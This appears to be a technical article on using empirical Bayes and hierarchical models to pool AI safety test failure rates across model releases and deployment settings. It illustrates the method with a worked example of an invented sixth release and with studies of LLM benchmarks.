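# Empirical Bayes pooling of AI safety test results across model versions and deployment settings

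## Failure rates, small samples and the idea of pooling

Empirical Bayes is a family of statistical methods for estimating several related quantities at once. These methods use all the datasets together to estimate how the quantities vary across the group, then use that shared distribution to adjust each individual estimate. In AI safety testing, the quantities are the rates at which successive models give unsafe answers. Tests of earlier models might partly make up for a shortage of tests on a new one, but this depends on how similar the models are, which is hard to know before testing.

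### What a safety evaluation measures

In its simplest form, a safety evaluation counts unsafe responses. An evaluator draws prompts from a collection, sends them to a model, and has a person or a program mark each response as safe or unsafe. The failure rate is the probability that the model gives an unsafe response to a prompt drawn from a stated distribution, and the share of unsafe responses in the test is an estimate of it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes such a test as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. It also explains that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the company means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built.

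The scores rarely all move the same way. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, whether the model is safer than Claude Opus 5 depends on the prompts. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. On single prompts, its rate of harmless responses was slightly lower, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

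Each failure rate belongs to one version in one deployment setting. A version is one fixed set of model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. A new release is a new version, and so is a fine-tune, an existing model trained further on extra data. A deployment setting consists of a version's users, prompts, system instructions, tools and safeguards. The setting matters even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. The tests did not include the additional safeguards that the company applies in production, so the results describe a setting that its customers do not encounter.

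One part of a deployment setting is its operational profile, the software engineering term for the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Suppose a version fails on 1% of English prompts and 6% of prompts in a second language. If 90% of prompts are in English, its failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. If only half are in English, the rate is 3.5%, even though the model is the same.

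The kind of task matters as much as the mix. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose own experiment has failed. She argues more generally that a result can be valid for the conditions of the test without supporting a broader claim.

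### Why the data run short

If every combination of version and setting has its own failure rate, a developer with four versions, ten languages and three sets of tools has 120 rates to estimate, and testing each combination with 400 prompts would mean grading 48,000 responses. New versions also arrive quickly. The Opus 5.5 card is dated September 22, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) dated its report on the next model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, ten days later. Gray Swan runs each new release on its own safety benchmarks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which held 78 model reports in late 2026. The benchmark for safeguards against chemical misuse covered 54 models, while the one for agents that cheat on ordinary tasks covered only 20.

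Agents are expensive to test because a single trial may involve many steps. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of repeated runs by always choosing the prompt whose next response should reduce their uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, this needed 43–44% fewer responses on average than spreading the runs evenly. It helped little on 100 harmful prompts because the model responded to nearly all of them the same way. Choosing prompts carefully is therefore worthwhile, but it helps least on plain refusal tests, where failures are few.

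Human grading keeps samples small too. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, people rated 360 safety cases and found 13 failures, or 3.61%, with a 95% interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. The Claude model alone had 3 failures in 90 cases, with an interval from 0.69% to 9.43%, so the upper end was almost fourteen times the lower end. The study also compared two ways of instructing the models and found 6 failures in 72 cases under one and 1 in 72 under the other, a sixfold difference that was still compatible with chance (p = 0.116).

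Repeating the same prompts is a poor substitute for testing new ones. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a test with three responses per prompt, in which 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. A small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts produced a failure all three times. Fifty prompts asked three times each can therefore give much less information about the failure rate than 150 different prompts asked once. The calculations that follow assume one response per prompt and independent draws.

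### Zero failures in fifty prompts

Suppose an evaluator sends 50 prompts to a new version and finds no unsafe response. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If the true rate is p, the probability of 50 safe responses in a row is (1 − p)^50. That comes to 61% when p is 1%, and it is still 8% when p is 5%. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to one in twenty:

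(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

Medicine has a shortcut for this sum. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication: with no events in n cases, and n above 30, the upper limit is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3, and from the fact that the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 50 prompts the rule gives 6%. (A two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail, reaches 7.1%.)

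By the same rule, lowering the upper limit to 1% requires 300 prompts without a failure, or about 475 with one failure. Lowering it to 0.1% requires 3,000 prompts without a failure. Even that limit may be too weak for a large service, because a million prompts a day would produce a thousand unsafe responses at a failure rate of 0.1%.

### Priors and the beta distribution

Bayes' rule lets an assessor use what they know from testing similar models. The prior is the probability distribution the assessor gives to an unknown rate before using that rate's own data. The posterior is the distribution Bayes' rule produces by combining the prior with those data.

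For a rate, the usual prior is the beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 and has two positive parameters, α and β. Its density at a rate θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). It is popular because the arithmetic is so easy. After y failures in n prompts, a Beta(α, β) prior becomes a Beta(α + y, β + n − y) posterior, the same update that Kher and colleagues apply to each prompt in their benchmarks. The posterior mean is

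(α + y) / (α + β + n).

So the prior works much like an earlier test with α failures in α + β prompts. Numbers such as α and β, which set the shape of the prior, are called hyperparameters. We can also describe the prior by its mean and spread instead. For a given mean, a larger α + β makes the prior narrower.

With 0 failures in 50 tests, the choice of prior noticeably changes the estimated failure rate. The flat prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, gives a posterior mean of 1/52, or 1.9%. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice for an assessor who claims no prior knowledge, gives 0.5/51, or 1.0%, about half as much. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, drew attention to such conflicts and argued that real prior information is especially valuable when no event has occurred yet. They also concluded that it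 is "better to be candid than conservative", warning that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations.

Suppose the assessor has grounds for a Beta(3, 97) prior, which has a mean of 3% and carries the weight of about 100 prompts. After 50 clean responses, the posterior is Beta(3, 147), with a mean of 2.0% and a 5% chance that the rate is above 4.2%. With a flat prior, that threshold would be 5.7%. The difference comes entirely from the prior's hyperparameters, 3 and 97. A developer that wants to release a model has an interest in choosing favourable values, which is one reason to take them from data instead of from anyone's judgement. Empirical Bayes estimates the hyperparameters from the related datasets themselves and then applies Bayes' rule to each dataset.

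### Five earlier releases and a sixth

The example used from here on is invented. A developer has tested five earlier releases of a model, each on its own set of 400 prompts from a common pool, and counted the harmful answers. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions.

| Release | Harmful answers in 400 | Observed failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
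| 1 | 12 | 3.0% | 1.7–5.2% |
| 2 | 8 | 2.0% | 1.0–3.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 5.0% | 3.3–7.6% |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5% | 1.4–4.5% |
| 5 | 6 | 1.5% | 0.7–3.2% |

Together the five releases gave 56 harmful answers in 2,000, or 2.8%. The developer has now built a sixth release and tested it on only 50 prompts. Suppose none of the 50 answers was harmful.

One option is to analyze each version separately, which statisticians call no pooling. The sixth release then has an observed failure rate of 0% and an upper limit of 5.8%, which is higher than the observed rate of any earlier release. This approach requires no assumption about how similar the releases are, but it ignores the 2,000 graded answers from the earlier ones.

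At the other extreme, complete pooling merges all the data as if the six releases shared a single failure rate. That gives 56 failures in 2,050 prompts, or 2.7%, with an interval of roughly 2.0% to 3.4%. The interval is narrow, but it hardly depends on the sixth release, which supplies only 50 of the 2,050 prompts. If 10 of that release's 50 answers had been harmful, a rate of 20%, the pooled estimate would have risen only to 3.2%. This is a serious defect in a safety test, which ought to catch a release that has suddenly become worse.

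Partial pooling estimates each release's failure rate from both its own data and the group's. This moves the estimate from the release's observed rate towards the group's value, which is called shrinkage. The estimate moves further when the release has fewer prompts or when the releases are more alike. Their likeness is measured by the between-version spread, which is the standard deviation of the true failure rates across versions, excluding sampling noise. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, describes complete pooling and no pooling as the limits of partial pooling when the spread is zero and infinite, respectively.

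The tutorial's baseball data show why a compromise is attractive. Eighteen players each had 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season, and together they got a hit in 27% of them. Roberto Clemente had the highest rate, with 18 hits (40%), and hit 35% over the rest of the season. Max Alvis had the lowest, 16%, and later hit 20%. Both players' later rates were closer to the group's average. But Thurman Munson went from 18% to 32%, well past the average, so shrinkage does not guarantee an accurate estimate for any single player. It reduces error over the group as a whole, while a safety assessor usually has to answer for one particular release.

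The method also requires judging which rates belong in the same group. Unknown rates are exchangeable if shuffling their labels would not change one's joint beliefs about them. For example, the shares of broken eggs in six unmarked cartons from one farm are exchangeable, but they no longer are once we learn that the fourth carton was dropped.

Exchangeable rates need not be equal. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses*, a tutorial on analysing trials of one treatment in several subtypes of a disease, assumes that the effects differ but are exchangeable, so a good result in one subtype raises expectations for the rest. It is less clear whether 56 harmful answers from five releases should shift expectations about a sixth in the same way, because the developer knows which release is which and changed something each time. An assessor with 50 prompts from the new release has to decide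 how much weight to give the earlier 2,000, and the first step is to estimate how much the five true rates differ, after allowing for chance variation in the test results.

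## Estimating the shared distribution and the pooled rates

The observed failure rates of the five earlier releases run from 1.5% to 5.0%, partly by chance and partly because the versions really differ. An assessor who can separate the two knows how far to trust each release's own result. The empirical Bayes procedure has four steps:

1. Record the failures and the number of prompts for each related version.
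2. Choose a family of distributions for the true rates, such as the beta distribution.
3. Estimate the hyperparameters from all the counts together.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to each version, using the fitted distribution as the prior.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating the hyperparameters, because five releases give only five data points about how releases differ.

### From Robbins to the baseball players

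The name "empirical Bayes" comes from Herbert Robbins, a statistician at Columbia University. In 1956 Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, considered an estimation problem that comes up again and again, each time with a new unknown value from the same unknown prior. He showed that the accumulated observations can take the place of the prior. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, his estimate for a case with x events is

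(x + 1) × (number of cases with x + 1 events) / (number of cases with x events).

An insurer could therefore estimate the claim rate of customers who made no claim this year by dividing the number who made one claim by the number who made none. The formula assumes nothing about the shape of the prior, but it needs many cases. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* uses 9,461 car insurance policies, and even then a fitted gamma distribution gives less erratic estimates for customers with many claims. The formula fails with five releases. One release gave 8 harmful answers and none gave 9, so the estimated rate for the release with 8 would be zero. A small group needs a prior with a fixed shape and only one or two hyperparameters.

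James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, reached shrinkage by another route. They proved that when estimating three or more means from normally distributed measurements, there is always a better method, in total squared error, than using each measurement as the estimate of its mean. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explained the result as empirical Bayes and used it to predict the later averages of the 18 baseball players described earlier. After a transformation to make the noise about equal across players, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the shrunken ones 5.01. Shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

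The improvement was so large because 45 at-bats provide little information about a hitter. Each estimate gave only 21% of the weight to the player's own record and 79% to the group's average. Efron and Morris also admitted to choosing examples where they expected the method to work well, though they said they had suppressed no negative results.

### The shrinkage weight

The normal distribution gives the simplest version of the formula. Suppose the true rates θ vary across versions with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the between-version spread. A test of one version gives an observed rate z, which varies around that version's θ with sampling variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of θ is proportional to

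exp[−(θ − μ)² / 2τ²] × exp[−(z − θ)² / 2σ²].

Multiplying the two terms adds their exponents. The sum is still quadratic in θ, so the posterior is normal as well, and completing the square gives its mean:

(μ/τ² + z/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²) = μ + w(z − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from the version's own test. It rises with the spread and with the number of prompts, because more prompts make σ² smaller.

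Estimates from smaller datasets therefore shrink more. Efron and Morris showed this with infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities of El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate had 29% more infections than expected, but its sample was so small that the estimate fell to 3.5% above expectation. The city with the second-highest rate had 21% more, based on much better data, so its estimate fell only to 19% and now ranked above the first city's. Similarly, the estimate for a new release with 50 prompts shrinks more than the estimates for the earlier releases with 400.

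In practice, μ and τ are unknown. The observed rates vary because the true rates differ and because of sampling noise. These two sources of variation are independent, so the variance of the observed rates is τ² + σ² on average. We can calculate σ² from the number of prompts, and subtracting it from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ². *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) uses the same weight to estimate language models' accuracy on each topic, and sets the estimate of τ² to zero whenever the subtraction gives a negative number.

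### Fitting a beta prior to the five releases

A normal prior allows negative failure rates, which is awkward when the rates are close to zero. The beta distribution avoids this. Its mean is μ = α/(α + β) and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1). The method of moments sets α and β so that this mean and variance match those estimated from the data.

For the invented example, the mean of the five observed rates is 2.8%. Their squared deviations from it, added up and divided by 4, give a variance of 1.825 × 10⁻⁴. If every release had a true rate of 2.8%, tests of 400 prompts would still produce a variance of

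0.028 × 0.972 / 400 = 0.680 × 10⁻⁴.

Subtracting leaves 1.145 × 10⁻⁴. This needs a small correction, because the sampling variance is slightly lower on average when the true rates differ. Dividing by 1 − 1/400 gives 1.147 × 10⁻⁴, and the square root is a between-version spread of 1.07 percentage points. Then

α + β = 0.028 × 0.972 / (1.147 × 10⁻⁴) − 1 ≈ 236.2,

so α is 2.8% of that, or 6.6, and β is 229.6. The prior is Beta(6.6, 229.6). It counts for about as much as 236 prompts put to the new release itself, although it comes from 2,000 prompts put to the old ones. The discount reflects how much the releases differ.

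Marginal likelihood is the main alternative to moments. For given hyperparameters, the probability of y failures in n prompts, averaged over all the rates that the prior allows, is

C(n, y) × B(α + y, β + n − y) / B(α, β),

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y prompts out of n and B is the beta function. Multiplying this probability over the five releases gives the marginal likelihood, and a computer can search for the α and β that make it largest. Here the answer is close to Beta(11, 382), with a spread of only 0.8 points. Maximum likelihood tends to underestimate a variance when there are few groups, because it makes no allowance for having estimated the mean from the same data.

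James and Stein's approach gives a third answer. When the group's mean is estimated from the data, their formula sets the weight on the group, 1 − w, to (N − 3)σ²/S, where N is the number of versions and S is the sum of the squared deviations. This makes 1 − w correct on average, whereas the method of moments is designed to make τ² correct on average. With N = 5 the two methods give quite different results, and the James–Stein weight implies a spread of 1.7 points.

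| Method | Between-version spread | Prior's weight in prompts | Pooled rate, 0 failures in 50 | 4 failures in 50 | 10 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 0.8 points | 393 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Moments | 1.1 points | 236 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| James–Stein weight | 1.7 points | 90 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 8.9% |

All three methods are reasonable, and with fifty releases they would give nearly the same estimates. But with only five, the choice of method almost doubles the estimate for a release that failed ten times, so a developer should choose a method before seeing the new release's results.

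### Pooled rates for the sixth release

With the moment estimates, the pooled rate for the sixth release after y failures in 50 prompts is (6.6 + y)/286.2. The release's own data have a weight of 50/286.2, or 17%.

With no failures in the sixth release, the pooled rate is 2.3%, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3.9%. Without the earlier releases, the upper limit was 5.8%. If the sixth release resembles the other five, pooling lowers the limit to 3.9%, which the assessor could otherwise reach only by running about 75 prompts without a failure.

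Four failures give a raw rate of 8%, which pooling shrinks to 3.7%. That is below the 5.0% observed for the worst earlier release, so a reader who saw only the pooled figures might not notice anything unusual.

Ten failures in the sixth release's 50 prompts give a raw rate of 20% but a pooled rate of 5.8%, which is badly misleading. The posterior gives only a 5% chance that the true rate is above 8.2%, while the 95% interval from the 50 prompts alone runs from 11% to 33%. Under the fitted prior, the probability of ten or more failures was about 3 in 100,000. This suggests that the sixth release does not belong with the others, but the formula cannot detect that because it assumes all the releases belong to the same group. Robust mixture priors, which include a vague alternative to the old data, can reduce the prior's weight in such a case. At the very least, an assessor should publish the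 raw count next to the pooled rate.

The estimates also depend on whether the new release is included when fitting the hyperparameters. The figures above use only the five earlier releases. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* includes every case in the fit, even the one being estimated, because this improves accuracy when all the cases come from the same population. Suppose the sixth release has ten failures and the developer refits the moments with all six releases, weighting their observed rates equally. The estimated spread then rises from 1.1 to 6.9 points, the prior's weight drops to about 10 prompts, and the sixth release's pooled rate becomes 17.6% instead of 5.8%. This is a much safer answer for the sixth release, but it lets a single test of 50 prompts determine the estimated distribution for the whole family, and the earlier releases then hardly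 borrow information from each other.

### When the estimated spread is zero

Suppose instead that the five earlier releases had given 11, 12, 10, 12 and 11 harmful answers. The total is still 56 and the mean is still 2.8%, but the variance of the observed rates is only 0.044 × 10⁻⁴, about a fifteenth of what chance alone should produce. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance gives a negative number, so the estimated spread is zero and the prior's weight is infinite.

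The fitted prior is now a single point at 2.8%, so the estimate for the sixth release is 2.8% whether none or all of its 50 answers are harmful. The method now pools the releases completely, although no one decided that they were identical.

Five tests of 400 prompts would produce an estimate of zero about one time in six even if the true spread were 1.07 points, and more than 40% of the time if it were half a point. Gelman (2011) points out that an estimate of zero usually means that the data contain little information about the variance, not that the variance is close to zero.

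Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, proposed adding a weak penalty to the likelihood to rule out an estimate of zero when zero is implausible. When the ordinary estimate is zero, theirs is about one standard error above it, and the difference between the two disappears as the number of groups grows. The user's guide for Stan recommends the same idea, expressed as a gamma prior on the spread. Applied to the five nearly equal counts, with a normal approximation, the penalty gives a spread of about half a point. Ten failures in the sixth release would then give a pooled rate of 3.5%, which is better than 2.8% but still too low to cause much concern. The penalty prevents an estimate of zero, but it cannot supply the missing information about how much releases differ.

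The problem is worse when every earlier count is zero, which is common in tests of severe harms. The estimated mean and spread are then both zero, and the moment formula for α + β divides zero by zero. The marginal likelihood is largest for a prior concentrated at a failure rate of exactly zero. That prior gives any failure in the new release probability zero, so the posterior is undefined if one occurs.

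Applying the rule of three to all 2,000 clean prompts together gives an upper limit of 0.15%, which covers a new release only if it has the same rate as the old ones. If rates can differ between releases, the assessor has only five observations, all of them clean. Suppose that some releases are of a worse kind, which 400 prompts would be sure to expose. Even if releases are independent draws from one population, the worse kind could make up as much as 45% of them by the same 95% reasoning, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. To conclude more than this, the assessor has to state a prior belief about how much releases differ, because the counts do not supply one.

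### Keeping the uncertainty in the hyperparameters

Ordinary empirical Bayes treats the fitted hyperparameters as exact, but in the running example they are far from certain. If the true rates are roughly normal, the five observed rates give an 80% interval for the spread of about 0.5 to 2.5 points. At the low end, the prior carries as much weight as about 1,050 prompts, and ten failures in the sixth release give a pooled rate of 3.6%. At the high end, it carries as much weight as 43 prompts, and the pooled rate is 12%. The spread can remain uncertain even with more groups. With 36 cities, Efron and Morris still regarded values of the between-city variance from 0.004 to 0.037, a ninefold range, as likely.

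Full Bayes, also known as hierarchical Bayes, gives the hyperparameters a prior of their own and averages over them:

p(θ | all data) = ∫∫ p(θ | y, α, β) × p(α, β | all data) dα dβ,

where θ is the new release's rate and y its own count. Each pair of hyperparameters contributes in proportion to how well it agrees with all the data, including those from the new release. Ten failures in 50 are much less surprising under a large spread than under a small one, so they shift weight towards large spreads and the estimate shrinks less. Full Bayes thus makes some of the correction that came from refitting with six releases, but without replacing one overconfident estimate of the spread with another.

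*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives an approximate correction to the posterior variance for the simplest case, in which N other measurements have equal noise and the group's mean is fixed in advance. It adds 2/(N − 2) times the square of the distance by which shrinkage has moved the estimate. This hardly changes the uncertainty of estimates near the group's average, but greatly increases it for those that have moved far. For a baseball player whose early average was two standard errors above the group's, the interval becomes about 60% longer. Checks on real data are still needed to show whether such intervals contain the true rate as often as they should.

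Full Bayes requires choosing a prior for the hyperparameters. A textbook example uses 70 past experiments on tumours in rats to help interpret a new one. According to Gelman (2015), the book describes the beta prior by its mean, α/(α + β), and by (α + β)^(−1/2), which is roughly proportional to the spread, and tries to be vague about both. The AM207 course notes fit the same data by empirical Bayes and by full Bayes, and both methods produce shrinkage. The choice of method matters little with 70 experiments, but with five releases, even a prior that looks vague can determine the result.

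Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, fitted a full Bayes beta-binomial model to the accuracy of image models on a range of tasks. To allow a wide range of values, they gave α and β independent exponential priors, each with a mean of 10,000. Under these priors, the probability that α + β is below 400 is less than one in a thousand, but the likelihood and moment estimates of α + β in the running example are both below 400. Using the same priors for five releases would therefore push the analysis strongly towards complete pooling.

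Longjohn and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a strong prior led to the correct conclusion that one model was better than another, while an analysis without a prior did not. But the prior carried as much weight as 4,000 questions and had a mean of 52.5% for the better model and 50% for the other, so much of the conclusion was already in the prior. A developer could obtain a favourable safety result in the same way, so an assessor should repeat a full Bayes analysis with several priors on the spread and publish all the results.

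### What the James–Stein theorem guarantees

Supporters of shrinkage often cite the James–Stein theorem, and its exact terms matter. Suppose there are N independent measurements z₁, …, z_N, each normally distributed around its own true value θᵢ with the same known variance σ². Let z̄ be their average and S the sum of their squared deviations from it. If N is at least 4, the estimates

z̄ + [1 − (N − 3)σ²/S] × (zᵢ − z̄)

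have a lower expected total squared error than the measurements themselves, whatever the true values are. If the estimates shrink towards a point chosen in advance instead of the average, three measurements are enough. The theorem does not require the true values to be similar or to come from a common distribution. When they are very different, S is large and the estimates hardly move.

The guarantee covers the sum of the errors, not each error separately. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* illustrates this with a simulation of ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all of the first nine values, but it nearly doubled the squared error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

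Another chapter, *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, simulated 1,000 seasons for the 18 baseball players, with 90 at-bats each. Shrinkage made the estimates worse for four players, the two best hitters and the two worst. The shrunken estimate for Roberto Clemente, the best hitter, was below his true average in all 1,000 seasons. The chapter notes that the stakes would be higher if the players were cancer drugs, and they would also be higher for model releases. Accuracy matters most for a release that is much worse than its predecessors, and shrinkage is least accurate for such a release.

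The running example also fails to meet the theorem's conditions. The counts are binomial, which matters little in the baseball data but more when failures are rare, and the sixth release has eight times the sampling variance of the others. Squared error penalizes an estimate that is two points too low the same as one that is two points too high, which few safety assessors would accept. The theorem does not show that shrinkage beats every alternative, and other sensible priors may do better. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026), a study of priors that language models suggested for small regressions, notes that the no-harm guarantee holds only in comparison with a flat prior.

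Efron and Morris's limited-translation estimators protect outliers by restricting how far shrinkage can move an estimate. In the simplest form, the assessor shrinks each estimate as usual but moves it no more than D standard errors from the observed rate. For the sixth release, one standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, calculated from the group's rate of 2.8%. With D = 1, the limit leaves the estimate for no failures at 2.3%, but raises the estimate for four failures from 3.7% to 5.7% and the estimate for ten failures from 5.8% to 17.7%.

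This protection sacrifices fairly little accuracy on average. One version that Efron and Morris tried on the baseball data kept 80% of the reduction in error from shrinkage. It also lowered the worst expected squared error for any single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average. Clemente's estimate rose from .290 to .351, very close to his later average. But the limit made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, whose bad start really was bad luck. No rule can distinguish a player like Clemente from one like Munson with only 45 at-bats. For a safety test, an assessor could limit only how far shrinkage lowers an estimated failure rate, accepting some false alarms so as not to explain away a real deterioration.

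### The limit set by between-version spread

A developer short of tests for a new release might consider running more prompts on the old ones, which are still available and whose results nobody is waiting for. This helps surprisingly little. Suppose there are K earlier versions, each tested on enough prompts to give a sampling variance of σ², and no data yet on the new one. The variance of the error in predicting the new version's rate is

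τ² + (τ² + σ²)/K.

The first term arises because the new version's true rate differs from the group's mean. The second comes from estimating that mean from only K versions. More prompts on the old versions reduce only σ², so the variance cannot fall below τ²(1 + 1/K) even with unlimited prompts. With unlimited versions as well, it cannot fall below τ².

In the running example, if the spread of 1.07 points is correct, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 1.23 points. Testing each old release on 4,000 prompts instead of 400 would add 18,000 graded answers and lower it to 1.18. Testing the new release on 50 prompts would lower it to 1.09, and testing it on 200 would lower it to 0.85. Adding fifteen more old releases, with 400 prompts each, would lower it to 1.11 without any test of the new one. It would also improve the estimate of the spread, whose precision depends mainly on the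 number of versions once each test is reasonably large.

These figures assume that the tests have no errors in common. Zou and Liu prove that if several sources share a fixed bias, combining them as if they were independent produces an estimate that converges on the wrong value while its stated uncertainty shrinks to zero. In their experiments, the errors of repeated answers from language models had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. Safety tests can also share a bias, for example if an automated grader overlooks one kind of harmful answer in all five earlier releases. This error will not show up in the estimated spread, and grading another 18,000 prompts with the same grader will only make the wrong rate look more precise.

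## Results of pooling in language model evaluation

Most published evidence on pooling in language model evaluation comes from pooling topics, tasks or prompts. It shows that a model's results on one topic can help estimate its results on another. The developer of the sixth release instead needs evidence that one release's failure rate helps estimate the next one's.

### Topics within a benchmark

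Fogliato and colleagues ran an early direct test of empirical Bayes on language models in 2024. They wanted to measure accuracy on narrow topics, such as the high jump, when a test has only a few questions on each. They compared three estimates for every topic:

- The direct estimate is the share of the topic's questions that the model answered correctly.
- The regression estimate is a prediction from the text of the questions, the model's confidence scores, and a separate constant for each model and each task.
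- The empirical Bayes estimate is an average of the other two, using the shrinkage weight. Each topic therefore shrinks towards its own prediction instead of towards one average for the whole group.

The test covered four small models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-3 Mini and OpenLLaMA 3B) and twelve multiple-choice datasets, each divided into at least 40 subgroups. The researchers drew a small sample from a dataset, computed the three estimates, and compared them with the model's accuracy on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times. On average, empirical Bayes had 30% lower squared error than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression. The empirical Bayes 95% intervals were about 20% narrower, and on most datasets they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. But this coverage is an average over subgroups, so the intervals for an unusual topic may miss the true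 accuracy much more often.

Another experiment used the same number of questions in every subgroup. For each method, the table gives the median across datasets of its squared error divided by the direct estimate's squared error.

| Questions per subgroup | Regression | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The squared error of a direct estimate is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so with 50 questions per topic, pooling reduced error about as much as eight more questions per topic would have (50/0.86 ≈ 58). In the running example, the fitted prior is equivalent to 236 extra prompts for a release tested on 50. The predicted gain is much larger there because the five releases appear to be much more alike than these topics were, but that similarity is estimated from only five data points.

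Pooling can also make estimates worse. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, the average squared error in thousandths was 1.0 for the direct estimates, 19.5 for the regression and 1.6 for empirical Bayes. Most of the subgroups were large, so the direct estimates were already precise, and the regression was too inaccurate to improve them much. Even with perfect weights and independent errors, combining the two would have lowered the error only to 19.5 × 1.0 / (19.5 + 1.0) = 0.95, and imperfect weights raised it to 1.6 instead. Empirical Bayes did have the lowest error on the other two text-generation datasets, SQuAD2.0 and TriviaQA.

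Having few groups also causes problems. In additional tests on tables of personal data, the plain regression beat empirical Bayes on the two datasets with fewer than ten subgroups. Fogliato and colleagues suspect that having so few subgroups led to a poor fit. Both methods still beat the direct estimates, which is mildly encouraging for a developer with five releases.

### Why pooling topics differs from pooling models

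Fogliato and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time to find out which kinds the regression relied on. Accuracy fell most when they dropped the model-specific constants or the confidence scores. Dropping the question text or the task labels made little difference. The regression's predictions differed between models but hardly varied across tasks for the same model.

Pooling worked mainly because each model performed at a similar level across topics. Analysing each model separately made empirical Bayes only slightly less accurate, so data from the other three models had contributed little. The results therefore give little reason to think that one model's level predicts another's.

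For the sixth release, this supports pooling its own results across harm categories. If its 50 prompts covered five categories with ten prompts each, pooling would make the five category estimates more stable. It would not add information about the overall failure rate, whose upper limit would still be 5.8%. Lowering that limit requires data from other releases, and the model-specific constants give reason not to assume that those releases have the same overall failure rate.

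The warning has limits because the four models came from four different developers, and successive releases from one developer may be more alike. The datasets also measured accuracy, not safety. The closest to a safety test was Toxigen, which tests whether a model can detect hateful statements, but a model that detects them well can still write them on request.

### Domains, tasks and agents

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has developed a full Bayes method for evaluations with several levels. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its software. In these evaluations, questions are grouped into subdomains and subdomains into domains, and several models may answer the same questions. The method estimates all levels together and shrinks each estimate towards the level above it.

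The first analysis pools two domains within one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% on reasoning (83–85%). Merging all 8,025 answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model instead puts overall accuracy halfway between the two domain estimates, with an interval that covers both. This is a sensible way to handle unequal samples, but the analysis does not show that pooling makes estimates more accurate. With so many answers, the domain estimates hardly move, and there is no larger test to check them against.

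The prior on the spread would matter much more in a small safety test. HiBayES works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and its prior for the spread between domains in this analysis is concentrated below about 0.2. Coding and reasoning were 1.8 apart on that scale, so it took thousands of answers to outweigh a prior that favored nearly equal domains. A second analysis, comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, uses the same prior for differences between models.

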